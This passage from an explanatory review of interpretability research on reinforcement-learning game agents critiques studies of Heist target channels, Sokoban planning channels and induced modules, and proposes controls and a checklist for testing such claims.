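| conv1a | The best value for the gem | Gem in 50% |

The agent could still navigate the maze, but it more often failed to collect anything when the constant was extreme. Steering vectors like those for the cheese agent were much less precise.

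The author thinks this happens because activity in these layers rises as the episode goes on, so adding a positive constant makes a layer resemble its state later in the game, when the blue key is gone and the green key is next. The size of the constant is roughly consistent with this explanation. The average activity of conv4a channel 18 rose by 11.8 over an episode, from −12.6 to −0.8. If each of the three keys contributed equally, collecting one would raise the average by 3.9. Adding 4.8, slightly more than that, sends the agent to the second key.

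By the same arithmetic, a constant of about 7.9 should send the agent to the red key. But in conv4a, the agent collected the red key most often when the constant was negative, even though a negative constant should have made the layer resemble an earlier stage of the game. The author is unsure why, and suggests that there may be some kind of wraparound. In conv2a, the agent needed a positive constant to collect the red key. The author concedes that it is hard to predict which constant will lead to which object.

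A constant in conv1a sent the agent to the gem half the time, compared with 3% at best in conv4a. This is also puzzling, because the gem comes after all the keys. The paper suggests that the red key is hard to reach with this method because it is always the last key, so the agent has the strongest tendency not to pursue it first. For the gem, the paper's explanation is that an edit in the first layer acts before the network has computed which target comes next, so it can bypass the learned order.

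The author also warns that adding a constant may change the agent's target through a different process from the one it normally uses. The constant shifts every unit equally, including those that hardly change in normal play, so it can produce patterns that the layer never produces by itself. To imitate normal play more closely, one could add a steering vector equal to the layer's activity just after the agent collects the blue key minus its activity just before. If the author's explanation is right, this vector should send the agent to the green key at least as reliably as the constant does.

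### Negative activity at places still to visit

To find out why the levels rise, the author plotted each channel's average activity over complete episodes. The average jumped whenever the agent collected an object. The maps behind these averages showed strongly negative activity along the parts of the maze the agent still had to visit. When the agent collected an object, the activity around it rose to nearly zero. The author calls this spatial gating and notes that probes and sparse autoencoders had not revealed it because they do not show how activity changes over an episode.

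Spatial gating could explain the rising averages even if no channel encodes the target by its level. Suppose that a map has 64 places, that each remaining object sets ten of them to −8, and that the rest are at 0:

| Objects left | Average activity of the map | Activity around each remaining object |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | −5.00 | −8 |
| 3 | −3.75 | −8 |
| 2 | −2.50 | −8 |
| 1 | −1.25 | −8 |

The average rises with every object collected only because fewer places are negative. An experimenter could use it to work out the next target, but the activity around every object is always −8.

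The T-shaped maze partly answers this objection, because every version had one object and the averages still differed. But those differences could come from the size of the negative region as well as from how negative the activity is there. Comparing the activity at the object's location, instead of the average over the whole map, would distinguish the two.

A further experiment tested whether the agent uses this activity by setting it to zero in chosen regions of the cross-shaped maze. The edit did not block any path. When three of the arms were edited, the agent went to the object in the fourth in 100% of tests. It avoided an edited region whichever object was in it.

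Editing 13 of the layer's 32 channels was enough to make the agent avoid every edited region. The author found this set by starting with all 32 and removing channels from the edit one at a time, as long as the agent still avoided every region. Removing one more lowered the success rate by up to 25%, depending on the channel.

The 13 channels are enough to produce the effect, but others may also carry the signal. If two channels carry the same information, this procedure can drop either one, so removing channels in a different order could leave a different set.

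The author regards the zeroing experiment as the strongest evidence for a code by level, in which the level of activity determines which object the agent pursues, because zero is within the normal range of activity. The experiment is good evidence that the agent depends on the activity at a place to decide whether to go there, but much weaker evidence for a code by level. Setting all the channels to zero in one region removes all the information this layer passes to later layers about that region, including whether it contains a key. An agent with separate channels for each object would therefore avoid the region too.

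To test whether the activity level itself matters, the experimenter could set a region to several values from normal play, such as −12, −8 and −4, and see whether the agent's choice of target changes. They could also give an empty arm the negative activity that normally surrounds an uncollected key. If negative activity marks places to visit, the agent should go to that arm.

The role of the negative activity is also unclear. The paper describes it both as a signal that a place is worth visiting and as a way to suppress future objectives until their turn comes. The zeroing experiment fits the first description better. If negative activity held the agent back from an object, zeroing it should draw the agent to the object, but the agent stayed away.

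The negative values may not explain the edit's effect. In many convolutional networks, a ReLU comes directly after the layer and turns every negative value into zero. If this network does the same, changing −12 to 0 has no effect on later layers, and the edit must have worked by removing positive activity from the same region. Setting only the negative values to zero, and separately only the positive ones, would show which values are responsible.

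### Where the network represents target and direction

The author also trained linear probes on each layer to predict the current target and the direction in which to move.

| Layer | Accuracy for direction | Accuracy for target |
|---|---|---|
| conv1a | 25.1% | 20.0% |
| conv2a | 42.7% | 96.6% |
| conv3a | 63.6% | 99.3% |
| conv4a | 51.7% | 97.6% |
| fc1 | 62.9% | 87.5% |
| fc2 | 67.3% | 76.8% |
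| fc3 | 21.1% | 20.4% |

With four equally common targets, guessing would be right 25% of the time. According to the author, the convolutional layers from conv2a to conv4a identify the target, and the fully connected layers fc1 and fc2 turn it into a direction. This would explain why edits to the convolutional layers can change the target without harming the agent's navigation. The division between the two stages is not sharp, though, since accuracy for direction is already 63.6% in conv3a, less than four points below its peak in fc2.

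In the first layer, individual channels specialise in particular objects even though the probe on the whole layer fails. Five channels identify the blue key with over 90% accuracy, another five identify the red key, and three identify the gem. The sharing between objects therefore appears only later in the network, and it cannot simply result from a failure to distinguish the objects in the first layer.

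Some of the difference between the single channels and the whole layer may come from testing them on different tasks. Detecting a red key is different from identifying it as the current target, because the red key is also on the screen while the agent is looking for the blue one. The baseline accuracy differs too. If the blue key appears in a quarter of the tested states, always answering "no" to whether it is there is right 75% of the time.

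Whenever the blue key is present, it is the next target, so a probe that can read all the blue-key channels should at least identify that target. A score below 25% suggests that the probe on conv1a fitted noise in its training data. This is a particular risk in the first layer because its maps are usually the largest.

The author says that the scores for both kinds of information collapse at fc3 because the network compresses that information into action probabilities and a value estimate. But if fc3 produces the action probabilities, the agent's next move has to be recoverable from it, since the agent chooses its moves from those probabilities. A score of 21.1% would then mean that the probe failed or that "direction" did not mean the next move. If fc3 computes only the value estimate, a low score is much less surprising.

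High probe accuracy in the middle layers does not show whether the network encodes the four targets as separate directions or as four levels of a single number, because a linear probe can separate them in either case. For example, suppose the activation x is 1, 2, 3 or 4 for the four targets, and the probe gives target k the score kx − k²/2. When x is 3, the scores are 2.5, 4, 4.5 and 4, so the probe correctly chooses target 3. It is also right for the other three levels.

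### Whether the sparse autoencoders confirm the sharing

The channels might be polysemantic, mixing a separate feature for each object. If so, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) might recover those features as separate latents. To test this, the author trained five SAEs on conv3a and five on conv4a, each with four times as many latents as the layer had channels. Each SAE processed one position in the feature map at a time.

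The SAEs explained nearly 100% of the variance. With an SAE's reconstruction in place of the layer's activity, the agent performed at 99.6% of its original level for conv4a and 102% for conv3a. But the latents, like the channels, responded to several objects at different levels rather than specialising in particular ones.

The author then compared editing channels with editing latents. In a maze with an object at the end of each arm, the author set one channel or latent to various values at a single place and recorded which object the agent pursued. Different ranges of values sent the agent to different objects. The pattern was broadly the same for channels and latents, so the author concluded that the sharing is a real property of the network and not a mixture that an SAE could separate.

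The high reconstruction scores show that the SAEs kept what the agent needs, but the latents could still be copies of the channels. An SAE on a layer with 32 channels would have 128 latents. Latents cannot be negative, so copying a channel that takes both positive and negative values might need two latents, one for each sign. Copying every channel would then take at most 64 latents. The copies would respond to several objects at different levels, because the channels do.

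Training five SAEs per layer does not remove this concern, because all five could have found the same easy solution. It would help to know how many latents were active at a typical place and whether their directions lined up with single channels. If the latents were sparse and most of their directions combined several channels, their agreement with the channels would support the author's conclusion. If the directions lined up with single channels, the SAE experiment would mostly have repeated the channel experiment.

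Even a good SAE might not show whether the network really represents the four targets as levels along one direction. A single latent can represent all four levels, so the results would look similar if the SAE had just copied the network's channels.

A further weakness of the single-place edits is that most of the successful ones used values beyond the 99.9th percentile of activations in normal play. They show that later layers can respond differently to different levels, but if the agent uses levels to choose its target in normal play, the choice must change within the normal range. The author accepts that these edits explore what the weights can do and do not reproduce natural behaviour, and relies on the zeroing experiment for causal evidence. That experiment tests places more than levels, so the causal evidence that the agent encodes its target by level remains incomplete.

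### Separating the target from progress through the level

The author interprets the added constants differently, taking the activation level as a sign of how far the game has advanced. This may be a better description than a code for target identity, but game levels with three keys cannot distinguish the two, because the agent has always collected no keys and has three left when the blue key is next, and has always collected two and has one left when the red key is next.

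The T-shaped maze does not fully separate them either. It kept the number of objects constant, but in a three-key level the red key becomes the target only after the other two keys are gone. A network could therefore treat a red key on its own as a sign that the level is nearly over.

Levels with fewer keys offer a way out. The game always adds keys in the same order, so a level with one key has a blue one. The experimenter could record the network in these five states:

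| State | Next target | Keys collected | Keys left |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-key level, at the start | Blue | 0 | 1 |
| Three-key level, at the start | Blue | 0 | 3 |
| Three-key level, after two keys | Red | 2 | 1 |
| Level without keys, at the start | Gem | 0 | 0 |
| Three-key level, after all three keys | Gem | 3 | 0 |

If a channel's activation depends on the next target, it should be the same in both blue states and the same in both gem states. If it depends on the number of keys left, it should be the same at the start of the one-key level as in the three-key level after two keys have been collected, although the targets differ, and it should differ between the two blue states. If it depends on the number of keys collected, it should be the same in the three states at the start of a level and differ between the two gem states.

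The maze, the agent's position and the location of the next target should be the same in all five states. The experimenter should measure the average activity over the whole map and the activity at the next target. If the average varies with the number of keys left while the activity at the target stays constant, that would mean the channels mark unfinished places and do not encode which object comes next.

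As another check, the experimenter can average the whole layer's activity separately for each target, which gives four points in a space with one axis per unit. If a single quantity such as progress sets the levels, the points should lie close to a line or a smooth curve, in the order blue, green, red, gem. If each target has its own pattern, the points are more likely to spread out in three dimensions.

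A more thorough test would train a second agent on levels that vary the order of the keys, so that the red key is the first target in some levels and the last in others. Colour and progress would then be independent during training as well as in the recordings, and a regression on both could measure how much each affects a channel. This takes another long training run, so it makes sense to record the five states first.

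These channels would be shared units under either explanation, as long as each one's activity depends on both place and either target or progress. The map shows where the agent still has to go, and the level may add which object comes next or how much is left to do. If the level adds nothing, the channels may just represent unfinished places, and it would be unsurprising that the agent uses the same ones for all four objects.

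The author saved 60 versions of the network during training, and most of the results come from one of them. The author found that spatial gating also appears in other versions but that the details of individual channels change during training, so channel 18 and the set of 13 channels may have different roles at other points. All 60 versions come from the same training run, and the author considers replication in other games and architectures the most important next step.

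The number of targets may not explain why this agent differs from the cheese agent. Mini and colleagues found eleven channels that track the cheese in a task with one object, and the thesis suggests that networks may represent goals differently when they have several. But the two agents also played different games, and the cheese agent's network had three times as many convolutional layers. To test whether the extra targets make the difference, one could train the small network on Heist levels that contain only a gem and compare its channels with those of the existing agent.

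## Checking that a finding is sound

The Heist study's conclusion could be right, but other explanations also fit its results. A few further experiments would rule out most of them, and the same experiments can be used to test any claim that an agent's units carry several variables.

### Fair controls for an edit

Changing any large group of units is likely to disrupt an agent's behavior. If the forager misses its food after an experimenter sets 12 channels to their mean values, the experimenter still has to show that doing the same to 12 other channels does less harm. Mini and colleagues made this comparison by resampling 11 random channels as well as the 11 that tracked the cheese's location.

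The experimenter should pair each chosen channel with another of similar variance, rather than match only the number of channels. Suppose activations have a standard deviation of 2 in the chosen channels and 1 in the others. Setting a chosen channel to its mean then changes the layer's activity about twice as much as doing the same to another channel, and might do more damage for that reason alone.

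A random direction is often an even weaker control. In a layer of 512 units, it carries on average 1/512 of the layer's variance, or about 0.2%, while the direction for reward might carry 10%, so removing the random direction would change almost nothing. A fairer control is a random mixture of recorded activity patterns that also carries about 10% of the variance.

The experimenter should also repeat each edit with values from normal play. This does not rule out a dormant pathway, so the comparison with copying the whole layer is still needed.

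### Lucky edits and unusual training runs

An experimenter who tries many edits will find some that seem to work. Suppose that 40 edits are each tested on 20 levels, and that each has only a 10% chance of success on any level, no better than a random edit. There is still an 83% chance that at least one edit succeeds on a quarter or more of its levels. Testing the best edit on new levels would show that it is no better than a random one. New levels also show whether a result depends on a peculiarity of the levels used to choose the units.

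Writing down a prediction before the test makes it harder to explain away a failure. For example, if activity in the Heist agent marks progress through the game, a positive constant should send the agent to the red key. If that prediction had been written down first, the better results from a negative constant in layer conv4a would clearly have counted against the explanation.

A finding from one trained agent may be an accident of its initial weights or early experience. Training the agent again from different random seeds tests this. If the finding holds in five out of five runs, we can be 95% confident only that it holds in more than about 55% of such runs. Checkpoints from a single run can't replace these extra runs because they share the same history, but they can show whether shared units were there from the start or developed as the agent learned the task.

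Even a real effect may explain little of what the agent does. Suppose the forager reaches its food in 90% of episodes, but in only 20% when all of a layer's activations are replaced with activations from unrelated states. If 12 units keep their correct activations and the rest are replaced, it succeeds in 55%, so those units restore (55 − 20)/(90 − 20), or half, of the lost performance. But replacing only those 12 units might lower success from 90% to 80%, which is 14% of the loss from replacing the whole layer. Both results can be correct if other units carry copies of the same information, so a study should report both.

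### The specificity table

To claim that an edit affects one variable, an experimenter has to measure its effects on the others. A specificity table has a row for each intervention and a column for each readout or behaviour that it might change. In this invented example, the experimenter removes one direction at a time from a layer of the forager's network:

| Direction removed | Reward readout | Location readout | Resource readout | Steps towards food | Turns back for water |
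|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | −80% | −5% | −30% | −60% | −25% |
| Location | −6% | −85% | −4% | −35% | −40% |
| Resource | −28% | −5% | −75% | −10% | −65% |
| Random, same variance | −5% | −5% | −6% | −4% | −5% |

The readouts come from probes on a later layer, because a probe that read reward along the removed direction would always lose 100%. The 80% fall in the reward readout means that the later layer still gets some reward information from elsewhere. The last row is an average over 200 random directions, none of which lowered any readout by more than 12%.

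**Reward and resource.** The 30% fall in the resource readout is well beyond what removing random directions produces, so the readout depends on something that the edit removed. The simplest explanation is that the reward and resource directions overlap. If later layers read each variable along the same direction that carries it, removing another direction at an angle θ to it lowers the readout by a fraction cos²θ, so a 30% fall corresponds to an angle of 57 degrees. Removing the resource direction should then lower the reward readout by about the same fraction, which fits the 28% fall observed. Two directions that aren't at right angles must also have at least one unit in common, but the table doesn't show which unit or how many.

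The directions for food and water could also overlap only because the two variables were correlated in the states that the experimenter used to find the directions. Each direction would then contain some of the other variable. Or the layer might carry a single quantity, such as value, that depends on both. Using states in which food and water vary independently would rule out the first explanation, and comparing states that have equal value but different amounts of food and water would test the second.

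Removing either the reward or the location direction affects the other variable's readout no more than a random edit does, so there is no sign that these readouts depend on each other. The 85% fall in the second row shows that the location readout can be disrupted, which the first row alone would leave in doubt. The two variables could still use the same units along perpendicular directions. To test this, the experimenter would have to edit single units and check whether both readouts change.

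The second and third rows suggest that location and resource have separate directions. The 5% and 30% in the first row are not evidence about this pair, because that edit targeted neither variable.

The behaviour columns are harder to interpret. The forager needs to know where it is to reach food or water, so removing location makes it worse at reaching both, even though the reward and resource readouts barely change. Someone who measured only behaviour might conclude that the location direction carries all three variables. Effects can also build up over an episode. For example, a forager that no longer walks to food uses less water, so it has less reason to turn back for a drink. Measuring the probability of the next step in a fixed set of states avoids this build-up.

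### Reading and changing plans in Sokoban

Two studies of agents that play Sokoban pass more of these checks than any work described so far. In this puzzle game, the player pushes four boxes onto four targets but cannot pull them, so one careless push can make a level impossible.

Both studies used the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), a network that Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019. It has three recurrent convolutional layers with 32 channels each, and every channel is a map of the board. The network runs all three layers three times before each move. It is trained without a model of how moves change the board, but it solves more levels when experimenters make it wait before its first move, which suggests that it may use the extra time to plan.

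Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether the agent plans. They guessed that, for every square, the agent represents the direction from which it will next step onto that square and the direction in which a box will next leave that square. Each variable can be one of the four directions or "never".

The linear probes read only the 32 activations at one place on the map. They were fitted on 3,000 episodes and tested on 1,000 episodes from other levels. Most squares have the value "never", so a probe could be highly accurate without predicting any movement. Each of the five values was therefore scored separately with F1, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1. In one set of results, the probes on the last layer scored between 0.80 and 0.84 for the four directions, while a probe on the raw observation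 of the same square scored 0 for three directions and 0.23 for the fourth. This baseline is weak because it uses only one square, whereas a recurrent layer can gather information from the whole board even before training.

The interventions are stronger evidence. Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long route. The agent normally takes the short one. They added the probe's weights for "never" to the activations along the short route, and the weights for the appropriate direction to those at the start of the long route. They counted an edit as successful only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. As a control, they added random vectors of similar length.

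| Layer edited | Agent's route, probe | Agent's route, random | Box's route, probe | Box's route, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% (± 32.7) | 56.2% | 31.5% (± 13.9) |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% (± 36.8) | 72.7% | 30.9% (± 25.8) |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% (± 37.9) | 80.6% | 4.1% (± 5.4) |

A random control needs several draws. On average, the random edits sent the agent the long way in about three levels out of ten, but the standard deviations across five random probes are as large as the averages, so a single random vector could have made the method look perfect or nearly useless. The 200 levels of each kind are also rotations and reflections of 25 designs, so they vary less than 200 separate designs would.

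Editing more squares on the long route helped when the added vectors were weak but hurt when they were strong. Bush and colleagues attribute the harm to strong edits pushing the activations off-distribution.

In another set of 200 levels, the obvious first push blocks a corridor and makes the level impossible. When it had no time to wait, the agent solved none of these levels. Edits that steered it into the corridor, or towards pushing the box out of the way, let it solve many of them. This is more convincing evidence than making an agent fail, because almost any damage can do that. In the second layer, the edits for the agent's route were highly successful, but those for the box worked no better than random edits.

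If the agent searches along the corridor, it should need more time for longer corridors. To solve at least half of the levels, it didn't need to wait when the corridor was two squares long, but it needed to wait three extra steps when the corridor was 14 squares long. The probes also found sensible routes in levels with extra boxes and even in levels where the experimenters had removed the agent, although these were selected examples.

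The checkpoint results are weaker evidence. Over the first 50 million of 250 million training steps, probes read plans more accurately from the networks that gained more from waiting. Both measures increase with training, so they would be correlated even if neither depended on the other. The main experiments also used a single trained agent, though the appendices report evidence of planning in other networks and in a second game, Mini PacMan.

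### Explaining the plans from the weights

A probe combines 32 channels, so it cannot show whether any one channel specialises. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, inspected the channels of another DRC agent one by one. They had trained it for two billion steps on images instead of symbols. They sorted its 96 channels by hand:

| Group | Channels | What the activity marks |
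|---|---|---|
| Box movement | 20 | Squares from which a box will move in one particular direction |
| Agent movement | 10 | The same for the agent |
| Next action | 8 | The agent's next move |
| Combined path | 29 | Movement in two or more directions |
| Objects | 8 | Targets, and sometimes boxes or the agent |
| Unlabelled | 21 | Unclear |

The box, agent and combined groups make up the 59 "path channels". To test whether these store the plan, the experimenters erased what a channel had carried over from the previous step and let the network recompute it from the observation. Doing this to all 59 lowered the solve rate by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. Erasing a random 37 of the path channels lowered it by 41.3%, so the number of channels erased doesn't fully explain the difference. But the controls were not matched for variance, so erasing path channels may do more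 damage simply because they are more active.

In a second test, Taufeeque and colleagues edited the channels to make the agent choose a different action. Editing the box channels worked 86.3% of the time, only slightly more than the 82.5% for an earlier probe. Editing the channels for the agent's own movement worked 53.2% of the time, compared with 20.7% for the probe. According to the paper, the probe did worse because probes also put weight on channels that are merely correlated with the plan. Editing four of the next-action channels worked 99.7% of the time, but this is less impressive because those channels feed almost directly into the choice of action.

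The study stands out for its account of how the network builds a plan. Some kernels (the filters of the convolutional layers) copy activity in a "box right" channel one square to the right, which extends a route forward from the box. Others copy it one square to the left, which extends a route backward from the target. Weaker kernels add turns by passing activity to a channel for another direction. At a wall, the network adds negative activity, which the same kernels carry back along the route, erasing the route. If two directions compete at one square, their channels inhibit each other until the stronger one wins.

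We can use an account based on weights to predict what the agent will do in situations it has never met. If the network chooses whichever route connects first and most strongly, it should sometimes choose a longer route over a shorter one. Taufeeque and colleagues tested this by starting the network with two partly finished routes in its memory, one of 13 squares and one of 7, each missing two squares. It chose the longer route. When the longer route was missing three squares and the shorter one two, it chose the shorter. This was a good test, but they ran it on only one level.

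They also found that activity fades along very long routes, which explains why the agent fails on large boards. Multiplying the kernels that update the hidden state by 1.2 let the network solve zigzag levels of up to 25 by 25 squares, up from 15 by 15. A small probe chose the actions, because the original output layer accepts only one board size. For a 40 by 40 level, the main text gives a factor of 1.4, but according to the appendix, 1.2 works and the network gets stuck in a loop at 1.4.

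The role of negative activity was tested by making it positive in cases from 512 levels where the network was about to erase part of a route. This prevented the erasure in 85.1% of cases in channels that store distant moves, but in only 48.9% in channels for the next ten or so steps, where negative activity also has other uses.

The study repeated its main findings on four more training runs, labeling the channels automatically. All five networks had channels for near and distant moves and kernels that extend routes, and most showed clear competition between directions. The labels are less certain, because the automatic method counted 31 box channels in the original network, compared with 20 by hand. In the checkpoints, the competition between directions appeared after about 19 million steps, less than 1% of training.

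The account is incomplete. It does not explain how the agent decides when to switch between boxes, or why moving an irrelevant obstacle sometimes changes the plan. The neat kernels are averages, and most of the individual ones differ from the ideal pattern, often by being shifted or covering an extra square. A regression on 17 features, such as the positions of objects and future moves, predicted the box channels' activity with an average correlation of 0.66. Squaring this suggests that the features account for less than half of a typical channel's variance, though Taufeeque and colleagues regard the correlations as lower bounds because the features are simple yes-or-no values.

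### How far the Sokoban channels are shared

About 40% of the channels represent movement in a single direction, and 30% combine several directions. Even the specialised channels serve all four boxes, much as the Heist channels serve four targets. A route's position in the map shows which box it belongs to. Separate channels for near and distant moves let the network plan for two boxes to cross the same square in different directions at different times.

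Some channels mix different kinds of information. One responds strongly to targets and, with the opposite sign, to the future positions of boxes. Another signals that the next action is "right" but also responds to planned box moves. These descriptions are informal, and the published regression results measure only how well all 17 features together predict each channel. Testing the individual coefficients on held-out episodes would give a proper count of shared channels.

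The link to reward is more speculative. Taufeeque and colleagues suggest that path channels also work somewhat like a value function, and that the critic probably counts their active squares. If so, the same channels would represent both routes and predicted reward. They did not test this, but one could easily do so by comparing the critic's output with the number of active squares in states where route length and the number of unfinished boxes vary independently. Sokoban has no supplies to maintain, so neither study can show whether these channels also represent resources.

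The studies agree on the main point, that the agent stores future moves on a map and uses them to act. They used separately trained agents and different methods, so this finding is unlikely to be a fluke. But they share a co-author and an architecture whose maps match the board square by square. A network without such maps might store its plans quite differently.

### Testing the method on a known answer

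In an ordinary agent, nobody knows which units represent which variables, so a method can give consistent results and still be wrong. One solution is to test the method on a network where the experimenter has built in a known answer. For example, an experimenter can take a layer in which one unit represents reward and another represents location, rotate its activity, and adjust the next layer's weights to undo the rotation. Both units then mix the two variables in known proportions.

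A test of single units should classify both units as shared, and a search for directions should recover the original two directions. If the recovered reward direction is tilted 10 degrees towards the location direction, moving the activity by 1 along it will change the location reading by sin 10°, or about 0.17. This shows how much error to expect before anyone tries the method on an unknown layer.

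A method should also give a negative result when the agent does not use a variable. To test this, the experimenter could train a forager that sees a water gauge but never runs out of water. A probe may still decode the gauge reading from the network, but interventions should show that the agent does not use it. These tests are easier than real cases, where a trained network may use many more variables and store them less neatly, so failing a test is more informative than passing it.

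In *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules*, Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle (2025) trained PPO agents in a way that encouraged their networks to divide into modules, or groups of units, that people could recognise. The agents learned three small grid tasks: finding the correct one of two keys, reaching a goal among moving obstacles, and a three-dimensional version of the obstacle task. They saw the coordinates of objects relative to themselves, so a sensible division would have one module for each axis of movement.

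The actor had two hidden layers of 32 units. Soligo and colleagues gave each unit a position and added a penalty to the training objective:

penalty = λ Σ log((d − 0.95)|w| + 1)

Here w is a connection's weight and d is the distance between the units it connects, which ranges from 1 to about 1.41. For small weights, the penalty on the longest connections is about nine times the penalty on the shortest. During training, the method also swapped the positions of units when this lowered the penalty. Finally, the experimenters removed the weakest connections and trained the network further without the penalty.

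An algorithm then grouped the units into modules with strong internal connections and few external ones, and checked that units in the same module also had correlated activity. A module's isolation is the share of its connection strength that stays inside it, so a module with a total weight of 45 inside and 5 across its boundary scores 0.9. At the strongest penalty tested, isolation averaged 0.95 over ten seeds in each task.

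To find out what each module did, they set all its parameters to −50 and counted the agent's moves over 10,000 episodes. These are the results for two agents on the key task:

| Penalty | Module disabled | Up/down moves | Left/right moves | Episodes solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | None | 51% | 49% | 94% |
| Strong | Vertical | 2% | 98% | 35% |
| Strong | Horizontal | 97% | 3% | 39% |
| Weak | None | 50% | 50% | 99% |
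| Weak | Vertical | 5% | 95% | 40% |
| Weak | Horizontal | 72% | 28% | 16% |

Each module controls one axis when the penalty is strong. When it is weak, disabling the horizontal module leaves more than half of the left/right moves in place but reduces the agent's success more, which suggests that the two functions still overlap.

However, the two columns of moves always add up to 100%, so a fall in one forces a rise in the other. The table does not show whether the remaining moves are any good. For the three-dimensional task, Soligo and colleagues argue that the other modules still work because disabling one did not increase the share of actions that ended in failure. But disabling the forward/backward module lengthened the average episode from under 3 steps to about 25, so any one action was less likely to end it. The share of episodes that ended in failure rose from 23% to 60%. The value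 of −50 is also an extreme edit, and there was no control that changed an equal number of randomly chosen weights.

The correct answer is only partly known here, because the experimenters encouraged separate modules but did not specify them. The penalty may also have made it harder for the agents to combine information they needed. When modules emerged, returns fell by only 0.8% on the key task but by 11.4% and 12.5% on the obstacle tasks. To tell whether a step right will hit an obstacle, an agent has to combine the obstacle's positions on every axis, which fully separate modules cannot do. Consistent with this, the most strongly separated networks relied more on the goal's position and less on the obstacles. The study therefore shows that agents can learn separate modules when a penalty encourages them, but not that ordinary agents have them.

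### A checklist for published claims

- Did reward, location and resources vary separately in the recorded states?
- Were there more shared units than chance would produce, and more than in the untrained network?
- Did the edits do more than random edits of the same size and variance?
- Did the experimenters measure the variables that were not supposed to change?
- Does the effect still appear with activations from normal play?
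- Did they test the final choice of units and edits on new levels?
- How many separately trained agents showed the same pattern?
- How much of the agent's performance do the reported units preserve on their own, and how much is lost without them?
- What result would have counted against the claim, and did anyone write it down in advance?
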